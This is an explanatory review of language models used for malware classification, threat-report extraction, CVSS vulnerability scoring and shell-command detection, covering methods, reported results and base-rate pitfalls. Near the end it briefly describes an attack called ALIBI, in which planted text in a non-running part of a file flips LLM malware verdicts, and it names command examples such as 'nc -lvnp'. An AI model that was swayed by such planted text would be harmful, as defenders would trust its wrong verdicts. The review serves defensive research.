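# Language models for malware classification, threat reports, vulnerability scoring and shell-command detection: methods, reported results and reliability

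## What are language models asked to do in cybersecurity, and how is success measured?

Language models are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text. In cybersecurity, researchers use them to judge whether programs are malicious, extract facts from reports about attackers, rate newly disclosed vulnerabilities, and find suspicious commands in logs. This work is mostly reading, and security teams receive more material than they can get through. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) published 40,009 vulnerability entries in 2024, over 38% more than the year before, according to *From Description to Score* (Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues, 2025). By mid-2024, its analysts had worked through fewer than a tenth of the 12,700 entries that had arrived since February.

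The wider field includes more ambitious systems that hunt for unknown vulnerabilities, attack test networks or write patches, and *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 100 papers on them. The reading tasks are easier to score because each ends in a short answer that someone can compare with a reference answer, although the reference answers have their own problems.

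### The four tasks

**Malware classification** is the task of deciding whether a program file is malicious or harmless. Compiled programs consist of machine instructions, so a common first step is to run them through a decompiler, which turns the instructions back into approximate, readable source code. Chawla and Prasad (2026), in *A Decompilation-Driven Framework for Malware Detection with Large Language Models*, decompiled Windows programs with Ghidra and put the resulting C code into a prompt that allowed two answers, true for malware and false for anything else. One 187-kilobyte backdoor program became about 2.5 megabytes of C, and they had to leave out many files whose code was too long for the models.

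**Threat-report extraction** means pulling specific facts out of a threat report and recording them in a fixed format. A threat report is a written account of an attack, an attacker or a campaign, published by a security firm or agency for defenders. In *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025) gave models whole reports, averaging 3,009 words, and asked for the threat group (a named attacker that analysts track over time), the campaign's start date, the vulnerabilities the group exploited and the way it got in. For a report on an APT37 campaign, the correct record gives "APT37" as the group and "spear-phishing link" as the way in, which means an email that lures a chosen victim to a malicious address.

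In **vulnerability scoring**, the model reads a CVE entry, which contains the public identifier and a short description of one known software flaw. It then produces a vector in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a string of eight abbreviated ratings. CVE-2024-0204, for example, describes a flaw in the file-transfer product GoAnywhere MFT that lets an unauthorized user create an administrator account through the administration portal. Its vector begins AV:N/AC:L, short for an attack vector of "network" and an attack complexity of "low". The eight ratings mean that an attacker can exploit the flaw over the network, with low complexity, no prior privileges and no help from a user; that the damage stays within the vulnerable component's security scope; and that the impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability is high. A fixed formula converts the vector into a base score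 from 0 to 10, in this case 9.8, which falls in the "Critical" tier. There are 2,592 possible vectors, so a random guess is unlikely to match all eight ratings.

Demand for automatic scoring has grown since 15 April 2026. Until then, NIST, the standards institute that runs the NVD, scored nearly every vulnerability. It now scores only those that attackers are known to exploit or that affect federal or otherwise critical software (Dixit, Dong and Li, 2026, *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models*).

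**Shell-command detection** means deciding whether to flag a line that a person or script has issued to control a computer. One example worth flagging is `nc -lvnp` followed by a port number, which makes the machine wait for an incoming connection and can give an intruder remote control. Detection is difficult because attackers also use ordinary tools. Stamp (2022), in *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning*, gives the example of certutil, a Windows program for managing certificates that can also download files. Sometimes a single line isn't enough to judge by. Lin, Guo and Chen (2024), in *Intrusion Detection at Scale with the Assistance of a Command-line Language Model*, describe a user who downloads a file, saves it under the name "python" and then runs "python", a command that looks innocent by itself.

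### Kinds of model and ways of using them

Two families of language model appear in this work, and *Information Security Based on LLM Approaches* (Gong, Li and Li, 2025) distinguishes them by how they learn. Encoder models such as BERT learn by filling in hidden words using the text on both sides. Lin and colleagues trained one on 30 million command lines. For example, if the first word is missing from a line that fetches a script from the web and runs it, that word is probably "curl" or "wget", the usual download tools. After enough training, the model can turn any command into a list of numbers that captures much of what the command does. A small classifier on top, called the classification head, then converts the numbers into a probability that the command is malicious. An encoder model can only choose among the answers its head provides and does not write text.

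Generative models, such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, learn to predict the next word from the words before it, so they give their answers as text. The same model can return a verdict, a record or an explanation, depending on the request, but software then has to find the answer in the text. When Dixit and colleagues asked Phi-3.5-mini, a small open model from Microsoft, for CVSS ratings of 2,000 vulnerabilities, 11 replies were correctly formatted but unusable because a rating was missing or had a value that does not exist in CVSS.

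There are three main ways to use a model. In zero-shot use, it receives only instructions. In few-shot use, the prompt also contains a few worked examples. In fine-tuning, the model is trained further on examples of the task. Adding more examples to the prompt does not always help. Jafarikhah and colleagues tried zero, two, five and ten on 6,000 CVE entries, and two worked best. Fine-tuning does not have to change the whole network. Dixit and colleagues trained a set of extra weights equal to 0.33% of Phi-3.5-mini's size on about 40,000 past CVEs, which took two and a half hours on one Apple chip. In their classification experiments, Lin and colleagues trained only the head and left the encoder unchanged.

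In all of these uses, the model takes one input and gives one response. An agent instead works in a loop, where the model picks a tool, software runs it, and the output goes back to the model for the next decision.

### The conventional rivals

Language models compete with methods that need little computing power and have been used for decades. The oldest are signatures and rules. A signature is a fixed pattern, such as a byte sequence from a known malicious file. A rule is a condition that an expert writes, for example that a certain command with certain options should raise an alert. Both run fast and are easy to explain, but they tend to miss variants that nobody anticipated.

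Malware researchers also train classifiers on hand-built features. *LCC-LLM* (2026) lists the usual ones: byte sequences, patterns of machine instructions, the system functions a program imports, fields in the file header, and entropy, a measure of how random the bytes look. A tree-based classifier such as XGBoost combines many small decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no tests on those features. Such classifiers perform worse when malware authors compress or scramble their code or change their methods.

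The standard low-compute baseline for text is TF-IDF. It counts the words and word pairs in a document, gives more weight to those that are rare in the collection, and feeds the result to a simple classifier that learns how strongly each word or pair is associated with each answer. Dixit and colleagues tuned and tested all their TF-IDF systems in nine minutes without a graphics processor. On the 2,000 vulnerabilities mentioned above, their logistic-regression version put 65.3% in the right severity tier. Phi-3.5-mini scored 20.8% zero-shot and 69.6% after fine-tuning. Comparing only the two Phi results shows a gain of nearly 49 points, but the fine-tuned model is only about four points more accurate than the TF-IDF baseline.

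How good a model looks depends on what it is compared with. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) recommend testing simple models alongside complex ones. They found that a simple linear classifier beat a published neural network at detecting vulnerable code, on the network's own dataset.

### Where the right answers come from

Scoring a model requires labels, the answers that someone has recorded as correct. In all four tasks the labels can be wrong.

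Malware labels usually come from antivirus products. Many researchers use VirusTotal, a service that scans a file with many antivirus engines. In *Measuring and modeling the label dynamics of online anti-malware engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020) surveyed 115 papers that use VirusTotal and pointed out that the engines often disagree, so researchers combine their results in different ways. If one team labels a file malicious when a single engine flags it and another team requires ten, the same file can be malicious in one dataset and benign in the other.

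Human annotators label threat reports, some of which are ambiguous. One passage in the APT37 report, read out of context, supports both "spear-phishing link" and "unknown" as the label for how the attackers got in. Mezzi and colleagues treat the link as correct, which seems right, but reaching that answer takes careful reading.

CVSS labels come mostly from the NVD's analysts. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that these analysts disagree, that other organizations score the same flaws differently, and that the NVD later revises its ratings. Jafarikhah and colleagues cite an experiment by Wunder and colleagues in which 68% of participants changed their CVSS ratings when they assessed the same vulnerabilities again.

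Labels for shell commands tend to come from existing detection systems. Lin and colleagues took theirs from a commercial product, which caught `nc -lvnp` but missed `nc -ulp`, a command that does much the same thing. Scoring against the product's labels would penalize a model for correctly flagging the second command, so Lin and colleagues separately measured detections the product had not made.

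Bad labels change results. *Towards Early Warning of Real-World Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a check of five public collections of bug reports that found 749 security problems filed as ordinary bugs. Correcting these labels changed the measured performance of prediction models. More recently, researchers have used language models to write the labels. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) warns that such labels can look correct but contain subtle errors.

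### Precision, recall and F1

A yes-or-no detector can be right or wrong in two ways each. It can flag a malicious item (a true positive, TP) or a harmless one (a false positive, FP), and it can pass a harmless item (a true negative, TN) or a malicious one (a false negative, FN). The standard measures are ratios of these counts:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}\qquad \text{false positive rate}=\frac{FP}{FP+TN}$$

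Precision is the share of alerts that are real, recall the share of malicious items that the detector catches, and the false positive rate the share of harmless items that it flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays low if either of them is low:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Chawla and Prasad's counts for Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, show why one metric isn't enough to judge a malware classifier. The model caught 204 of 240 malicious files, a recall of 85%, but it also flagged 260 of 330 harmless files, a false positive rate of 79%. Its precision was 44% and its F1 about 58%. On the same set, flagging every file would have given an F1 of 59%, and labeling every file harmless would have given an accuracy of 58%, compared with the model's 48%.

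With more than two possible answers there is an F1 for each, and researchers have to average them. Micro-averaging pools all the counts first, so common answers dominate; where each item has exactly one label and receives exactly one prediction, micro-F1 equals accuracy. Macro-averaging takes the plain mean over the answers, so a rare one weighs as much as a common one. The gap can be large. When Dixit and colleagues had their TF-IDF baseline predict severity tiers directly, over all 36,325 test vulnerabilities from 2024, accuracy was 67.1% and macro-F1 only 47.9%. The F1 for Medium was 77.1%, but for Low, a tier with fewer than 2% of the cases, it was 2.2%. The baseline had almost given up on Low, and accuracy barely registered it. (Some studies weight each answer's F1 by its frequency, which again favours the common ones.)

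Other measures suit particular tasks. For CVSS scores, a sensible measure is how many points off the predictions are on average. Where a model states its confidence, calibration error measures the gap between that confidence and how often the model is right. The scoring software is also worth checking. For one public CVSS test, *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) notes that the released code accepts the last vector that appears in a response, even if it isn't the final answer.

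### When attacks are rare

In the Llama example, 42% of the files were malicious, but nearly all the commands in a real cloud service's logs are harmless. Lin and colleagues collected 10 million test commands from one such service in three days.

Suppose an organization logs 10 million commands a day, of which 100 are malicious, and its detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. The detector catches 90 of the malicious commands, but it also flags 0.1% of the 9,999,900 harmless ones, or about 10,000. Only 90 of the roughly 10,090 alerts are real, so precision is about 0.9%. At one minute per alert, analysts would need about 168 hours to check each day's alerts.

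The general formula, with π for the share of items that are malicious (the base rate), r for recall and f for the false positive rate, is

$$\text{precision}=\frac{r\,\pi}{r\,\pi+f\,(1-\pi)}$$

Better recall hardly helps. A detector that caught all 100 malicious commands would still have a precision of only about 1%, because the false alarms swamp everything else. For half the alerts to be real, false alarms must be no more numerous than true ones, which means

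$$f=\frac{r\,\pi}{1-\pi}=\frac{0.9\times 0.00001}{0.99999}\approx 0.000009$$

or about 9 in a million, some 110 times lower than the 0.1% in the example. For nine alerts in ten to be real, the rate would have to be about one in a million.

Small tests cannot establish rates like these. If a detector raises no false alarms on 1,000 harmless commands, its true false-alarm rate could still be up to about 0.3% (at 95% confidence), or 30,000 false alerts a day in this organization.

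Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector. A journal version, Axelsson (2000), includes a medical parallel. If a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a test for it is 99% accurate, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

Stamp's command classifiers averaged over 99% precision and recall in testing. On a live stream of commands from client machines, they produced far more false positives than he had expected, which he attributed to the low base rate of malicious commands. He advised that such a detector should not raise alerts directly, or that its detections should at least pass through another filter first, such as a list of commands known to be safe.

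## Can a language model tell malicious software from harmless software?

Language models can separate malicious programs from harmless ones much better than chance, but the results depend heavily on the setup. A general model that is simply shown some code and asked for a verdict tends either to miss a lot of malware or to flag a lot of harmless software. Systems that add a classifier trained on labelled files do much better. For Windows programs, though, conventional classifiers with similar training are about as accurate and need far less computing power.

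### Turning a program into text

A compiler translates source code into machine instructions and discards most of what made the code readable. A compiled Windows program contains those instructions, a header that describes the file, a list of the system functions it uses, and text such as web addresses and error messages. Before a language model can learn from these contents, someone has to decide which pieces to treat as words.

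Some early researchers treated single bytes as words. In *Learning the PE Header, Malware Detection with Minimal Domain Knowledge* (2017), neural networks read only the first 328 bytes of each file, essentially the header. Bytes are awkward to treat as words because one may hold eight separate yes-or-no settings, the next a number, and the one after that a choice from a list. *EMBER* (2018) reported that LightGBM, a tree-based classifier similar to XGBoost, beat a recent neural network that read raw bytes. LightGBM used hand-built features and had no special tuning.

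Larger units, such as machine instructions and system calls, carry more meaning and can also serve as words. System calls are the requests a running program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file or contact a server. The survey *Malware Clustering in the Wild* (2026) describes a method by Oak that treated the logged behaviour of Android apps as a low-level language and classified it with BERT. Such logs record what a program did, but collecting them requires running the malware on an isolated machine, and it may not show its harmful behaviour there.

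Generative models are trained on large amounts of ordinary code, so recent studies mostly give them decompiled code. The decompiler finds where each function begins and ends, reconstructs loops and conditions, infers the likely types of the variables and writes the result as approximate C. Other tools collect static facts, which are available without running the program, such as imported functions, readable text and signs of compression. Software then trims this material and puts it into a prompt. In *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection*, Basciano, Farina and Monteleone (2026) summarised each file in at most 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). For their main model they added up to 16 decompiled functions, favouring those that have rare capabilities, call sensitive system functions or are near the program's starting point.

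### What gets lost on the way

The decompiler cannot recover the original variable names, so it uses placeholders. It also has to guess at types and program structure, and Efe and Raina (2026) point out in *Multi-View Decompilation for LLM-Based Malware Classification* that different decompilers guess differently. Behaviour that is clear in one version of the code can therefore be obscure in another.

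Malware authors also deliberately disguise their code. In one Java file decompiled for *MalCVE* (Cristea, Molnes and Li, 2025), the malware author had scattered the letter V through part of the function name `getMBeanInstantiator`, and the program removed the extra letters when it ran. Cristea and colleagues wrote a tool that evaluates such expressions in advance and restores the real name.

Packing is harder to undo. A packed program stores its real code in compressed or encrypted form, with a small loader that restores it in memory, so a decompiler recovers little except the loader. Legitimate installers and copy-protection tools work in much the same way, so packing alone doesn't show that a program is malicious. Sava, Küchler and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAGE-CPG*, found that 31% of their test files were wrapped in packers, protectors or installers, and that harmless files were wrapped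 about as often as malicious ones. On average across eight models, 19% of the malware that the models flagged was wrapped, compared with 44% of the malware that they classified as harmless.

The last problem is program length. The programs in Sava and colleagues' collection averaged about 1,200 functions, and the largest had 49,519, but their system let a model read only about 40 functions per program. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model in the study, flagged 78% of the malware in the smallest fifth of files and 33% in the largest fifth.

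### Asking for a verdict

Chawla and Prasad tested four general models on decompiled code, and Llama's result, described earlier, was the worst. The files came from a 2017 collection of 1,419 Windows programs that accompanies the textbook *Malware Data Science*. All 428 malicious files were backdoors, programs that give an intruder remote access. Because the models have different input limits, each one classified a different subset of the files. The prompt contained the code, a static-analysis summary and an instruction to look for suspicious functions and patterns. It did not allow the model to explain its answer.

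| Model | Malware caught | Harmless files flagged | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 264 of 355 (74%) | 52 of 364 (14%) | 84% | 80% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 177 of 240 (74%) | 144 of 308 (47%) | 55% | 62% |
| Codestral | 169 of 234 (72%) | 104 of 169 (62%) | 62% | 58% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 204 of 240 (85%) | 260 of 330 (79%) | 44% | 48% |

Llama has the highest recall in the table but is the least useful model, because it flagged harmless files almost as often as malicious ones. A program that flagged 80% of files at random would have a recall of 80%, so the models are better compared by the gap between the share of malicious files and the share of harmless files they flagged. That gap is 6 points for Llama, 11 for Codestral, 27 for Claude and 60 for Gemini. Codestral would have had the same accuracy if it had labeled every file malware.

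A likely reason for the over-flagging is that harmless software does many things that look suspicious out of context. Backup tools read every file on a disk, browsers download programs, and password managers encrypt data, so a model prompted to look for suspicious functions will usually find some.

On the same 2017 collection, an XGBoost classifier that used static features reached an accuracy of 98.5%, with a recall of 100% and a precision of 95.6%. XGBoost had some advantage because it learned from 1,200 labelled files in the collection, while the language models were given no examples. That left at most 219 files for testing. The collection also contained only one type of malware, so there was less to learn. The result is good evidence that a trained classifier is the better choice when labelled files of the same kind are available, but weaker evidence about how it would handle unfamiliar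 malware.

Chawla and Prasad collected 120 malicious files from 2025, belonging to 49 malware families, and 28 harmless ones. For the harmless set, they chose system drivers and other low-level tools because these resemble malware. They fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro on 200 of the files from 2017, the 100 smallest malicious ones and the 100 smallest harmless ones. On the 2025 files, fine-tuning raised Gemini's recall from 59% to 84% and its accuracy from 64% to 83%. However, labelling every file as malware would have given an accuracy of 81%, only three fewer correct answers than the tuned model gave. The tuned model also flagged 6 of the 28 harmless files as malware. With so few harmless files, the true false positive rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 41%.

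Chawla and Prasad report that XGBoost's accuracy fell to 74% on the 2025 files, which they take as a sign that conventional classifiers are brittle. But they also report that it caught 106 of the 120 malicious files and correctly cleared 24 of the 28 harmless ones, which gives an accuracy of 88%, higher than the tuned Gemini's. The accuracy would be 74% only if XGBoost had cleared 4 harmless files and flagged the other 24. Either the reported accuracy or the counts are wrong, and until we know which, the comparison doesn't show whether XGBoost or Gemini did better.

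### Other inputs and smaller models

Efe and Raina gave models two decompiled versions of the same program, produced by the decompilers Ghidra and RetDec. They compiled 50 harmless utilities and 50 pieces of malware, including the Mirai botnet and the MyDoom worm, and ran five fairly cheap models five times each. Four of the five had a higher F1 score with both versions than with the better single version. F1 rose from 75.0% to 88.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, from 81.0% to 88.9% for Llama 3.3 70B, from 71.8% to 79.5% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 88.9% to 92.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5. It fell from 79.5% to 78.0% for Qwen3. Labelling every program as malware would give an F1 of 66.7%.

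Adding a second decompiler isn't always the best way to improve the score. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.3% with RetDec alone and 85.4% with both decompilers. For Flash-Lite, adding a checklist of suspicious behaviours to the prompt raised the score with RetDec alone to 90.1%, slightly higher than with the second decompiler. Efe and Raina treat that figure as an upper bound because the checklist may suit the malware in their test unusually well.

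In Efe and Raina's tests, the usual error was to miss malware, whereas Chawla and Prasad mostly saw false alarms. Both studies tested Llama 3.3 70B, so its many false alarms in Chawla and Prasad's study were evidently not a fixed property of the model. Efe and Raina used small, unpacked pieces of programs, defined harmful and harmless behaviour in the prompt, and asked for a short rationale before the answer, but the studies differ in too many ways to say which of these mattered.

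Model size matters less than one might expect, at least among small models. *Can Small GenAI Language Models Rival Large Language Models* (Meymani, Jelodar and colleagues, 2025) compared five models on 5,000 malicious and 5,000 harmless samples of source code. Its "large" models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The smaller Phi-4-mini was the most accurate, at 86%, catching 91% of the malware and clearing 81% of the harmless code. Qwen 2.5 reached 85%, and Llama 3.1 and Mistral both reached 82%. The smallest model, DeepSeek-Coder with 1.3 billion parameters, caught 94% of the malware but cleared only 14% of the harmless code, the same failure described earlier for Llama.

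These figures probably overstate how well the models detect malware. The samples come from the SBAN dataset, which takes its harmless code from general programming collections and its malicious code from malware archives. The two kinds may differ in style as well as purpose, and a model could use the style to tell them apart.

MalCVE decompiles Java programs, restores hidden text where it can, and asks a language model for a summary and a verdict. Cristea and colleagues report a mean accuracy of 97% on 3,839 files, with individual models scoring between 88% and 100%. All the files were malicious, so the 97% is a recall, and a program that called every file malicious would have scored 100%. The test did not measure how often MalCVE flags harmless programs.

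### Results with 2026 models

Sava and colleagues ran the broadest recent test, using eight 2026 models to classify 300 malicious and 300 harmless Windows programs. A fixed formula chose which functions the model read first, and the model could then ask for up to 30 more. It could also answer "suspicious", which would send the file to an analyst. This option is sensible because real security teams don't have to settle every case at once.

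Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 65% of the malware, marked another 12% as suspicious and cleared the rest. It cleared 94% of the harmless files and flagged 4%. Gemma 4 26B, at the other extreme, flagged 88% of the malware and 63% of the harmless files. DeepSeek V4 Pro called 41% of all files suspicious, and most of those were harmless. All eight models had the same instructions and limits, so the choice of model also affects how cautious the system will be. Reading more code did not reliably help. Gemma 4 26B requested the most extra functions, 14 per file, and had the lowest score.

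A single verdict from a newer model is still not reliable enough for automatic blocking. The 4% false positive rate is much lower than the 14% that Gemini 2.5 Pro had on Chawla and Prasad's files, although the two sets of files are too different for a direct comparison. Where nearly all files are harmless, a 4% rate would still block far too many of them.

Basciano and colleagues studied why a single verdict does so badly. They used System One decision models, a type introduced in September 2026. These models take a text and a question and return a probability for each permitted answer, without generating text. The test set had 4,703 malicious files from 2020 and 6,126 harmless ones. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen malicious file gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

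Thirteen models scored between 0.40 and 0.86 when asked only whether the program was malware. The models were then asked 32 narrower questions, such as whether the program writes code into another running process, and a tree-based classifier learned from labelled files how to weigh the answers. This raised every model's score, to between 0.91 and 0.98. For the main model, CLM-8B, a classifier trained directly on the numbers with which the model represents the text internally scored 0.994, compared with 0.72 for the model's own verdict. CLM-8B's representation of the file therefore contained evidence that was mostly lost in its yes-or-no answer.

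The final system, S1Mal, combines the 32 answers with the internal representation. It caught 93.5% of the malware with a false positive rate of 1.45%. A simple classifier that used the facts in the summary, without a language model, caught 88.2% with a false positive rate of 1.91%. The language model improved the results, but most of the performance was available without it. The difference may be larger at very low false positive rates. At a rate of 0.1%, S1Mal caught 59% of the malware and no other system in the main comparison caught more than 47%, though that threshold is based on only six harmless files.

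Breaking the verdict into smaller judgements does not by itself improve accuracy. *MARS* (Choi, 2026) gave six models the same static evidence on 1,195 Windows and Linux programs. In one version the model gave a verdict, and in the other it listed suspicious behaviours, which a formula converted into a score. The direct verdict was more accurate for all six models, by 3.7 to 20.9 percentage points. The smaller judgements probably did worse here because Choi set the formula's weights by hand, whereas Basciano and colleagues learned theirs from labelled files. When they tried an untrained formula, it did worse than a trained combination for all 13 models.

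### Naming the malware

Language models are much worse at naming a file's malware family, such as LummaStealer or AsyncRAT, than at judging whether the file is malicious. Naming is a separate task with many more possible answers. Analysts can use a malicious verdict to identify files that need attention, and a family name to link those files to earlier cases and known remedies.

Bai, Jelodar and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Malware Family Classification using Weighted Hierarchical Ensembles of Large Language Models*, tested four models on 200 malicious samples with ten possible labels. The labels are broad types of behaviour, such as worm, ransomware and spyware, not families in the usual sense. GPT-4.1 classified 71% of the samples correctly, Qwen3-4B 69.5%, GPT-5.1 67.5% and CodeLLaMA 42%. Combining the models' answers raised accuracy to 75%. The combined method gave more weight to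 the more accurate models and, where no label had a majority, chose a group of related types before the exact type.

Always answering "trojan" would already score 63%, because Bai and colleagues counted "trojan" and "backdoor" as the same answer and the two make up 63% of the samples. Macro-F1, which gives rare types equal weight, was only 0.48 for the best combination. A plain majority vote had the same macro-F1 and classified just two fewer files correctly, for an accuracy of 74%. Even that small advantage is doubtful, because the best combination's weights came from the same 200 samples used to test it.

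A more serious problem is that results in an appendix don't match the paper's description of them. Bai and colleagues tried five other wordings of the prompt and write that the differences were typically below 3–5%, but GPT-4.1 fell from 71% to between 14% and 17%, while Qwen rose to at least 85%. For three of the wordings, Qwen and CodeLLaMA have identical scores on every measure. The paper doesn't explain these results, and something other than the wording may have changed between the tests.

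Results are even worse when models must give the malware's true family name. Sava and colleagues had a language model compare the reports from their eight models with threat intelligence from VirusTotal. The reports matched VirusTotal on what the malware could do in 75–96% of cases and on its general type in 56–76%, but on its family in only 1–6%. This is probably because security companies make up the family names, and the code may contain no clue to them. Conventional classifiers can learn the names from labelled examples, and *EMBER2024* (2025) includes LightGBM models for this purpose.

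Cristea and colleagues tried to link malware to the CVE (catalogued vulnerability) it exploits, which would tell a defender what to patch. For example, the WannaCry worm spread in 2017 through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed almost two months earlier. The researchers' system, MalCVE, turns a language model's summary of a program into queries that search the descriptions in the National Vulnerability Database. It ranks the matches by similarity of meaning and by shared library names, and a language model then picks one of the top ten.

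On 620 files, the correct CVE was among the top ten 53% of the time on average, and 65% with the best model. The final pick was right 39% of the time. That is respectable for a search through more than 280,000 entries, but the files exploited only three CVEs, all from 2012 and 2013 and all with unusually detailed descriptions. Always naming the most common of the three would have been right at least a third of the time. Many CVE descriptions contain little beyond the affected versions, and accuracy fell by 8% when Cristea and colleagues included some of these. It fell by the same amount when they left hidden text in place, because the queries then lacked the telltale function names.

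### When is a language model worth the cost?

For large numbers of Windows programs, the conventional classifier is hard to beat. The LightGBM detector in *EMBER2024* caught 94.5% of malware at a false positive rate of 1%. Basciano and colleagues tested S1Mal on different files, so these results can't show which system is better, but S1Mal is clearly not the only one that performs well. S1Mal also takes about a second per file on a laptop, not counting the decompiler and other tools that must run first. MalCVE cost about $0.03 per file. At that price, scanning the 450,000 new malware samples that the testing institute AV-TEST registers every day would cost $13,500 a day, excluding harmless files.

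Reported results don't show that language models handle unfamiliar malware better than conventional classifiers, though they might be expected to, because they can use trained knowledge of what code does instead of relying on patterns from old files. Conventional classifiers do have trouble with change. In *MalDICT* (2023), LightGBM was trained on malware collected up to July 2018 and was extremely poor at identifying the behaviour of samples collected up to April 2023. But Chawla and Prasad's figures are too contradictory to show that language models do better, and in the best other test, a language model detected less than a simple classifier without one. On malware from a different source, S1Mal's detection rate dropped to 55%, while the simple classifier still caught 66%. Part of that gap comes from the classifier's looser threshold, and the two were almost equal at ranking malicious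 files above harmless ones.

Attackers can also mislead language models by planting text in a program, a weakness that feature-based classifiers mostly avoid. Basciano and colleagues cite an attack called ALIBI, which reversed 30 of 35 verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Pro by hiding a false story about a program's legitimate purpose in a part of the file that never runs. Planted text also cut the detection rate of Basciano and colleagues' own system, S1Mal, from 90% to 52%.

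The case for language models is stronger when the source code is readable. Packages that programmers download from public libraries often contain it, so no decompiler is needed. In *CASHEWS* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna missed 8.5% of malicious packages and wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless ones, with no task-specific training. It checked nearly all of 4,884 items for $7.74, or about 0.16 cents each. A low price also matters less where language models have no established rival. *MalDICT* did not train LightGBM on the part of its dataset that MalCVE uses, because nearly all of that part consists of scripts and the usual features describe Windows programs.

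A language model can also explain the verdict of a classifier that needs less computation. In *Accuracy and Efficiency Trade-Offs in LLM-Based Malware Detection and Explanation* (2025), LightGBM scores the file, a standard method calculates how much each group of features contributed, and a language model puts the result into words. The classifier's speed and known error rate stay the same. The features limit how informative the explanation can be, though. It might show that the file's text counted heavily towards "malware", but not what the program would do to a computer. Finding that out requires a closer look at the code, which is what tool-using agents such as Microsoft's Project Ire do.

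A language model could give a second opinion on the few files that cheaper tools can't settle. Even at a few cents per file, it would cost little compared with an analyst's time. This use is plausible, but Sava and colleagues did not test it. They excluded every file that one to nine VirusTotal engines had flagged because they had no reliable labels for those files, which are the ones where a second opinion would be most valuable.

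## Can a model with analysis tools explain what a malicious program does?

Agents can explain malware better than a model that sees one batch of decompiled code, because an agent can choose what to look at next. In 2026, the best systems completed a difficult malware investigation while experts reviewed their work. Explanations that nobody checks are less reliable. Models often describe single functions well but miss the most important code or fail to understand how the parts work together.

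### How an agent works through a file

Reverse engineering means working out what a compiled program does without its source code. Agents do this in much the same stages as human analysts. Microsoft announced one such agent, a prototype called Project Ire, in August 2025. According to Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale*, the agent receives a file with no clues about its origin or purpose and has to decide whether it is malicious.

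In the first stage, triage, automated tools identify the file's type, its structure and the parts that deserve attention. Two reverse-engineering frameworks, angr and Ghidra, then reconstruct the control-flow graph, a map of the possible orders in which pieces of code can run. This graph is the core of the agent's memory and guides the rest of the analysis.

Next, the language model examines and summarizes the important functions one by one. It can call several decompilers, search technical documentation and use sandboxes, which are isolated machines for running suspicious programs. The results go into a log that Microsoft calls the chain of evidence, which an analyst can use to trace the agent's conclusion back to the code. Before finishing, the agent can call a validator, which compares the claims in the agent's report with the log and draws on statements by Microsoft's reverse engineers.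 The agent then writes its final report and classifies the program as malicious or benign.

Microsoft published the agent's report on a program that disables antivirus software. The agent found one function that lists the process names of security products, such as avp.exe and 360Tray.exe, and another that finds running processes with certain names and stops them. These findings were good evidence of malware. The agent also wrongly described a third function as a possible defense against debugging. The validator flagged that claim as unsupported, and Microsoft later fixed the underlying problem by updating its decompiler rules.

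A validator can catch unsupported claims but may miss omissions when the agent never looked at the relevant code. Comparing several tools can reduce these omissions. Red Sky Alliance's *Automated LLM Malware Analysis* describes a system at the security company SentinelOne in which a coordinating agent manages separate agents, each running one reverse-engineering tool. The system evaluates the tools' findings before another agent writes the report.

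Planted text in a sample can mislead agents too, so analysts isolate the agent and verify its findings.

### Project Ire's two results

Microsoft tested Project Ire on two very different sets of files. The first contained Windows drivers, programs that usually control hardware and often run with broad access to the system. The malicious ones came from a public database of drivers that attackers have used to bypass security controls, and the harmless ones came from Windows Update. The agent had a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.83, and it wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless drivers. Using different sources for the malicious and harmless drivers may have made them easier to tell apart.

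The second, harder set contained nearly 4,000 files that none of Microsoft's other automated tools could classify and that were waiting for expert review. All were created after the language models' training data ended. The agent had a precision of 0.89 and a false positive rate of 4%, but its recall was only 0.26, meaning it missed about three-quarters of the malware.

The precision of 0.89 looks good partly because so many of the files were malicious. Microsoft did not give the share, but it follows from the other figures. Solving the earlier precision formula for the base rate π, with p for precision, r for recall and f for the false positive rate, gives

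$$\pi=\frac{p\,f}{p\,f+r\,(1-p)}=\frac{0.89\times0.04}{0.89\times0.04+0.26\times0.11}\approx0.55$$

So about 55% of the files were malicious, or somewhere between 50% and 60% if one allows for rounding in the published rates. Most collections of files contain far less malware. If only 1% of the files were malicious and the agent's recall and false positive rate stayed the same, its precision would be

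$$\frac{0.26\times0.01}{0.26\times0.01+0.04\times0.99}\approx0.06$$

or about 6%. Out of 10,000 files, the agent would correctly flag 26 and wrongly flag 396. In practice its false positive rate might be lower, because ordinary harmless files should be easier to recognize than files that had already defeated Microsoft's other tools. But even the better rates from the driver test would give a precision of only about 30%.

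By the same arithmetic, a "benign" verdict is little evidence that a hard file is safe. Out of 4,000 such files, the agent would flag about 650 and clear about 3,350, and roughly half of the cleared files would be malicious. Experts could therefore use the agent to decide which files to examine first, but they would still have to examine the rest.

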